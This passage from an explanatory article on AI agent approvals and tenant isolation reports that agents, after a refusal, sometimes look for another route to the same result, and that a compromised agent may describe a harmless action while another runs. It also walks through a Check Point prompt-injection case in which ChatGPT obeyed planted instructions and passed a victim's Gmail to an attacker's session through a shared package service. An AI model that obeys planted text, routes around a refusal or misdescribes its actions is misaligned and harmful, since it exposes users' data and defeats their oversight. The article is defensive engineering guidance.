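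These habits make it risky to infer a standing rule from past approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that people may keep approving requests because they are tired or under pressure to finish, so repeated approval doesn't necessarily show what they prefer. If a service automatically allowed role changes after Dana had approved ten in a row, company A could end up with a policy that exists only because she was tired.

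The practitioners also described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than anyone had asked. After a refusal, an agent may look for another way to reach the same result. This can be useful if the refusal was only about the method. But if Dana refuses to let the agent give a contractor access to bills, she probably doesn't want it to email the bills to the contractor either. The prompt could let her refuse either this method or the result. If she refuses the result, the decision point could block other operations known to produce it.

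### What the approver needs to see

A careful person can still approve the wrong action if the approval prompt describes it badly. Many coding agents write the summary that the user approves. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) warns that a compromised agent can describe a harmless action while a different one runs. Ordinary software should therefore write the approval prompt from the stored tool call and the service's own records.

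Surapani and colleagues want the prompt to show the operation, its arguments, the kinds of data involved, the sources that influenced the request and the authority the agent would use. The person should be able to approve once, narrow the request, edit it or refuse. If the support agent proposes Alice's promotion, Dana might see this:

```
Change:        Alice becomes an administrator of company A
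She could:     change roles, view bills, edit safety settings
Influenced by: ticket 812, written by Alice
Approval:      this change only, within 10 minutes
```

UT Austin's lecture slides give a similar example, in which an instructor approves publishing a make-up quiz. The approval covers the quiz, the student, the opening and closing times, a digest of the questions, and the condition that nobody has attempted it yet. The slides contrast this with a prompt that reads only "Approve deployment", which leaves those details unspecified.

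A tool call can have an unexpected effect even when it runs exactly as approved. Suppose Dana approves emailing company A's bills to the `finance-team` mailing list. Before the agent sends the email, someone adds an outside accountant to the list. The call is unchanged, but the email now also goes to the accountant. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this stale consent and proposes a trial run of risky actions, so that people approve the effect. In Dana's case, the approval would list the recipients, and any change to them would require a new approval.

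Several harmless approvals can also combine into something nobody meant to allow. On Tuesday, Dana approves adding a contractor to a group called "reports". On Thursday, she approves letting that group view bills. Neither prompt shows that the contractor will be able to see the bills. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recommends restating the work's purpose and showing the combined effect of the new action and earlier ones. For permission changes, the service can calculate this effect exactly by comparing who has access before and after.

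Once Dana approves an action, the service must carry out only that action. The gate in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* converts each proposed action to a standard form, checks that every approval refers to that same form, and uses up the permission before the action runs. This prevents two differently written versions of a request from sharing one approval by accident.

### Who may approve

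The right to approve an action doesn't include the right to change the rule about it. At company B, Sam may approve a $150 refund. If he chooses "always", he is proposing a rule for future refunds, and only B's policy administrators can set such a rule for the company.

Sam's own setting for refunds is already "allow", but company B's is "ask" and the stricter setting applies, so choosing "always" won't stop the prompts. The service should hide the "always" button when it would have no effect, or offer to send his choice to an administrator as a suggestion.

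The approval also has to come from a person. An agent that operates Sam's browser might be able to press the "allow" button itself, so the service should ask for confirmation on a device the agent can't control. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) suggests requiring authentication for consent to highly sensitive actions. A fingerprint or security key would show that Sam was present, though not that he had read the prompt.

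Some approvals affect people who never used the agent. The address Robb's agent shared was his own. But if Dana lets an agent share the home addresses of company A's staff, her approval shouldn't be enough unless A has given her authority over that data.

A standing approval should be as easy to withdraw as it was to give. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues warn in *Always-On Agents* (2026) that a stored credential can keep granting access long after the user meant it to end. The service can give every "always" rule an expiry date and list the rules on one page, showing when the agent last used each one. When Sam deletes a rule, the service should also cancel approvals that depended on it, including any that another agent received for part of the same task. It can stop unsent emails, though a buyer who has already read an address will still have it.

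## How are tenants kept apart when they share one AI service?

When companies A and B share an AI service, B's refund rules protect B only if the service applies them to B's requests and records. If a request from B runs under A's identifier, the permission check applies A's rules without raising an error, and A's data can appear in B's chat window. The service has to attach the right tenant identifier to every request and keep it attached in every component that handles the request.

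### What tenants share

| Shared component | How one tenant could affect another | Boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | After training on A's documents, the model repeats parts of them to B | No tenant's data in the training of a shared model |
| Servers | B's job reads files left over from A's, or A's heavy use slows B down | A fresh container for each job and a quota for each tenant |
| Caches | B asks a question that A asked earlier and receives A's stored answer | The tenant identifier in every cache key |
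| Search indexes | B's search returns A's documents, along with any instructions planted in them | A separate index for each tenant, or a filter that no search can skip |
| Agent memory | A note saved in A's session steers the agent in B's | A separate store for each tenant |
| Tool connectors | One credential reaches both tenants' records | A separate credential for each tenant |
| Administrative services | A's programs leave data or settings that B's programs load | No tenant's program may write anything that another tenant's program reads |

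The weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are the easiest of these to share. Answering tenant A's questions doesn't change them, so A's chats can't affect tenant B's answers through the weights unless the provider later trains the model on those chats. Database permissions can't restrict what a model has learned, so AWS advises letting only authorised users call a model trained on sensitive data.

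Caches are easier to get wrong. To save money, a developer might cache each answer with only the question's text as the key. If both companies ask "What is our balance?", the second would get the first one's answer. The key also needs to include the tenant, and usually the user, since Alice and Dana have different rights at company A.

### Following the tenant identifier

Suppose Alice signs in to ask the support agent for a report on September's usage, which takes several minutes to prepare. The login system looks up her company and creates a session with the identifier `company-a`. A consultant who works for two companies would have to choose one at sign-in and start a new session to switch, so that no conversation mixes the two.

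The agent's software keeps the identifier outside the conversation, where the model can't change it. The software uses the identifier to choose which memory, prompt and safety policy to load.

The software then puts the report on a queue, and a worker program picks it up later. The worker has no login session to consult, so the job has to carry the tenant with it:

```
job:        usage-report
tenant_id:  company-a            # from Alice's session
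user_id:    alice                # from Alice's session
args:       month = 2026-09      # written by the model
signature:  covers every field above
```

The signature, made with a key that the agent can't use, stops other programs from adding jobs under a false identifier. The worker should refuse any job that arrives without a tenant identifier, because a default such as "all tenants" would leak data when the field is missing. The same worker may handle a job for company B next, so it has to discard everything from Alice's job first, including temporary files and open database connections.

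To build the report, the worker calls a tool that fetches invoices. The tool should look up each invoice by both tenant and invoice number. If it used the number alone, the model could supply the number of one of company B's invoices, by mistake or because of planted text, and the tool would return that invoice to Alice.

### A database that returns only one tenant's rows

A large service may contain hundreds of database queries, and a developer who forgets the tenant condition in just one of them exposes other customers' data. Row-level security moves the condition into the database, which adds it to every query on a table.

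This matters most when a model writes the queries, as in company A's report builder. Suppose the service gives that program its own database login, `company-a`, which may read the table of balances. In PostgreSQL, two statements protect the table:

```
ALTER TABLE balances ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY own_tenant ON balances
    FOR SELECT
    USING (tenant_id = current_user);
```

Here `current_user` is the name of the login. In company A's session, the model now writes a query for company B's balance:

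```
SELECT available FROM balances
    WHERE tenant_id = 'company-b';

(0 rows)
```

If q(r) is the query's own condition on a row r, and p(r) is the policy's, the database returns only the rows for which

q(r) and p(r)

are both true. The query asks for B's row and the policy admits only A's, so no row qualifies. Whatever condition the model writes, it can't bring back a row that the policy excludes. The agent should report this result as "no record available", since a model might otherwise tell Alice that company B has no credits left.

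Many services use one database login for all tenants and have trusted code store the tenant in a session setting, which the policy reads. This needs fewer open connections and works when developers write the queries. It is unsafe when a model writes them, because in PostgreSQL an ordinary query can call a function that changes such a setting. The model could change the setting to company B and read B's balance.

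Some PostgreSQL accounts are exempt from row policies. A table's owner normally is, and developers often let their application log in as the owner because that account already exists. The statement `ALTER TABLE balances FORCE ROW LEVEL SECURITY` ends the owner's exemption, but superusers and accounts with the `BYPASSRLS` attribute still skip the policies. Views, which are stored queries that people can read like tables, can also bypass them. By default, PostgreSQL applies the policies that fit the view's owner instead of the person reading it, so a view that an exempt account created for a staff report could show every tenant's balance to anyone with access to the view.

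### Filtering documents before the model reads them

Agents often use documents to answer questions. Software searches an index for passages close in meaning to the question and adds them to the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. If companies A and B share the index, the best match for Alice's question about late invoices may well come from one of B's documents.

AWS recommends that the application send the user's rights to the search database as a filter, separately from the question, so that the model never receives documents the user may not view. Maheshwar's *Securing Knowledge Retrieval using SpiceDB and ReBAC* describes two ways to withhold those documents with SpiceDB, a permission system made by his employer. The application can get a list of the documents the user may view from SpiceDB and search only those, or it can search everything, check each result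 with SpiceDB, and pass on only the permitted ones. Both methods finish filtering before the model reads anything, and both check current permission records when the user asks the question, so a removed right takes effect without any change to the index.

His demonstration has two documents, one of which gives the number of paid holidays. When a user called Kim had access to that document, the model answered 50. After he deleted her right to view it, the model replied that its material didn't mention holidays. The example shows the mechanism working, but doesn't test it against attacks or with millions of documents.

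Checking permissions only after the search can leave the user with no results. Maheshwar's code retrieves four results. If 5% of a shared index belonged to company B and the results were picked at random, the chance that none of the four belonged to B would be 0.95⁴, or about 81%. The chance would be lower in a real search, which favours relevant documents, but other companies' invoices resemble B's and would still displace them. A service with many tenants can restrict the search to one tenant first, then check the user's rights to each result.

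Some services instead give the model all the data and filter its answer. AWS points out that a user can ask for the answer in another language or with the letters reversed, and that filters for sensitive data won't catch every variation. A model can also reveal a fact without quoting it, for example by telling Alice that a competitor pays less than her company does. The model may also have put the data in a tool call before the filter checks the answer.

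Early filters can fail too. According to Check Point Research's *Threat Intelligence News 2026 02 23* (2026), a code defect let Microsoft 365 Copilot summarise emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders even though their confidentiality labels should have kept them out. A filter on the answers might have caught some of those summaries, so it is still worth having as a second layer.

### One connector for every tenant

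A connector links agents to another system, such as a customer's accounts or project files. If it serves all tenants with one privileged credential, it is the most dangerous component they share, because it can read and change any tenant's records at any time, while a faulty cache can reveal only the answers it has stored. It also defeats the other boundaries between tenants. Row-level security has no effect if the connector logs in as the tables' owner, and the system behind the connector can't refuse a request for the wrong tenant because every request uses the same credential.

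The service can store a separate credential for each tenant and have code fetch the one that matches the session. If the model then requests one of company B's records during a session for company A, the system that holds the records rejects the request because A's credential doesn't cover it. A bug in the code that picks the credential could still expose B's records, but that code is small, and engineers can concentrate their tests on it. A gateway that holds credentials for agents, like the one Millstone and colleagues built, also needs to keep each tenant's credentials separate.

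#### Asana's connector

Asana, which makes project management software, released a Model Context Protocol server on 1 May 2025 so that customers could reach their Asana data from AI applications. On 4 June it found a bug. Asana told customers, in a notice quoted by the security company UpGuard (2025), that people at other companies who used the server might have been able to see some of their information. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* lists project details, team details, discussions and uploaded files among the data at risk.

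The failure was in ordinary software. Asana described it as a bug in its code, ruled out a hack, and did not blame a model. An editor of the SANS security newsletter *NewsBites* (2025) explains that the server didn't fully enforce access control, so users could reach the types of data they were allowed to see, but from other customers. The code may have checked whether a user could read tasks without checking whose tasks they were. But Lyons, who covered the bug for The Register, noted that Asana's incident report gave no details of the coding error, so the exact cause remains unknown.

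Asana took the server offline, quickly fixed the bug, and reset every connection, so customers had to reconnect manually. UpGuard praises the company for its speed and openness, but IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), a copy of Asana's status updates, shows that the company described the outage as maintenance on 5 June and did not mention a bug until 16 June, the day it notified customers. Customers therefore had no reason to look for other companies' data in their own chats for twelve days after Asana discovered the bug.

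UpGuard found no sign that anyone had viewed another company's data. Asana still asked customers to review what they had accessed through the server and delete anything that wasn't theirs, which suggests it couldn't rule this out.

Asana now keeps tokens for the connector separate from those for its ordinary API, to limit the damage if someone steals one. Separate tokens wouldn't help with a missing tenant check, which lets legitimate users see other tenants' data.

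### A clipboard between ChatGPT accounts

In June 2026, researchers at the security company Check Point found a way to pass data between ChatGPT accounts. They published it on 8 September, according to CNews' *Чужую почту в Gmail можно читать с помощью ChatGPT* (2026).

ChatGPT runs code in containers, which are isolated environments on its servers. Containers from different accounts couldn't contact one another or reach the internet directly. Willison (2026) had found in January that they could still install software (*What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment*). OpenAI let them fetch packages through internal proxies.

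Those packages came through an internal service that containers from many accounts could reach. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports that the service also let a container attach text or other data to stored items, and that any other container could then read that data. Check Point compared this to a shared clipboard.

An attacker could use the clipboard to get a victim's email only if the victim brought the attacker's instructions into a session, for example by sending a message in a shared chat that the attacker had prepared. In Check Point's demonstration, ChatGPT answered the victim's ordinary question and, in the same turn, read email from the victim's connected Gmail account and passed it to the attacker's session. The coverage mentions no real victims.

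The model failed by following an outsider's instructions, and the package service, which is ordinary software, failed by letting one account read what another had written. Storage that lets strangers exchange data across accounts is a vulnerability however the model behaves, although TechRadar presents the flaw as a matter of persuading the agent instead of abusing a vulnerability. The storage was also the part that OpenAI could fix with certainty. OpenAI confirmed to Check Point that it had taken the service out of use, which closes this route even if a model still obeys planted text.

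Checking the user's permissions wouldn't have stopped the theft, because the victim was allowed to read the mailbox. CNews recommends making ChatGPT ask before each use of a connected application. A user who had asked about something unrelated might then have noticed the request to use Gmail, if they read it.

### Shared, partitioned and dedicated deployments

A provider can reduce what tenants share, at a price.

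| | Shared | Partitioned | Dedicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| What tenants have in common | Programs, servers, database and search index | Programs and servers, while each tenant has its own database, index and credentials | Usually only the control plane and the provider's staff |
| Effect of one forgotten tenant condition | It can expose every tenant | It usually exposes only the tenant whose database is open | It exposes only one tenant |
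| Cost | Lowest, because tenants use the same capacity at different times | Somewhat higher | Highest, because each tenant pays for idle capacity |
| Administration | One upgrade covers everyone | Staff repeat each database change for every tenant | Staff repeat every upgrade, and copies can drift apart |

The cost difference is largest for the model itself. If fifty tenants each keep a model server busy 4% of the time, their combined work fills two servers on average, and a handful would cover the busy periods. Dedicated deployments would need at least fifty. Tenants can also share the weights more safely than any other component, so a sensible default is to share the model and partition the data, indexes, memory and credentials. A chain of clinics like company C might pay for dedicated servers because a leak of patient records would cost it far more.

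Partitioning replaces many small risks with one larger one. Forgetting a condition in a query no longer matters much, but code that opens the wrong company's database exposes everything in it. Tenants on dedicated servers also still share the control plane. ChatGPT's containers were separate, but they shared a service that delivered software packages, which few people would have thought to list as something tenants share.

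### Testing the boundary

An operator can check the separation with two test tenants, X and Y. The operator plants a marker in X, a random string such as `heron-7f3a91` that appears nowhere else, and then tries to retrieve it from Y. Using a different marker in each component (a document, a ticket, the agent's memory, an invoice) shows where any leak comes from.

- Search for the marker from Y, and ask Y's agent about the document that contains it.
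- Request X's records by their exact numbers, using Y's credentials and no model.
- Ask the same question in X and then in Y, to find answers that the cache has stored without a tenant.
- Try to edit, delete and add records in X from Y.
- Write a marker from X's container to every internal service it can reach, then look for it from Y's container.

The last of these would have exposed the shared clipboard in ChatGPT, without any need to fool a model.

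Each test needs a control in which X searches for its own marker. If X can't find it, the search may be broken, and Y's failure to find it proves nothing. Engineers should examine the text that reached the model in Y's session as well as the answer, because the model may receive X's document without mentioning it. After Y attempts to write to X's record, they should read the record from X's side, because an error message in Y's session doesn't prove that nothing changed.

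Most of these tests give the same result every time, so one run after each release is enough. UpGuard believes Asana's bug was in the connector from its first release. If so, requesting one test company's tasks from another's account might have revealed it before any customer connected.

Leaks between jobs that run at the same time are harder to find. If a worker mixes up two tenants once in 1,000 jobs, and the jobs are independent, a test with 100 jobs has about a 10% chance of catching it. With 3,000 jobs, the chance is about 95%. Running thousands of jobs is practical because a simple program can send the tool calls instead of a model.
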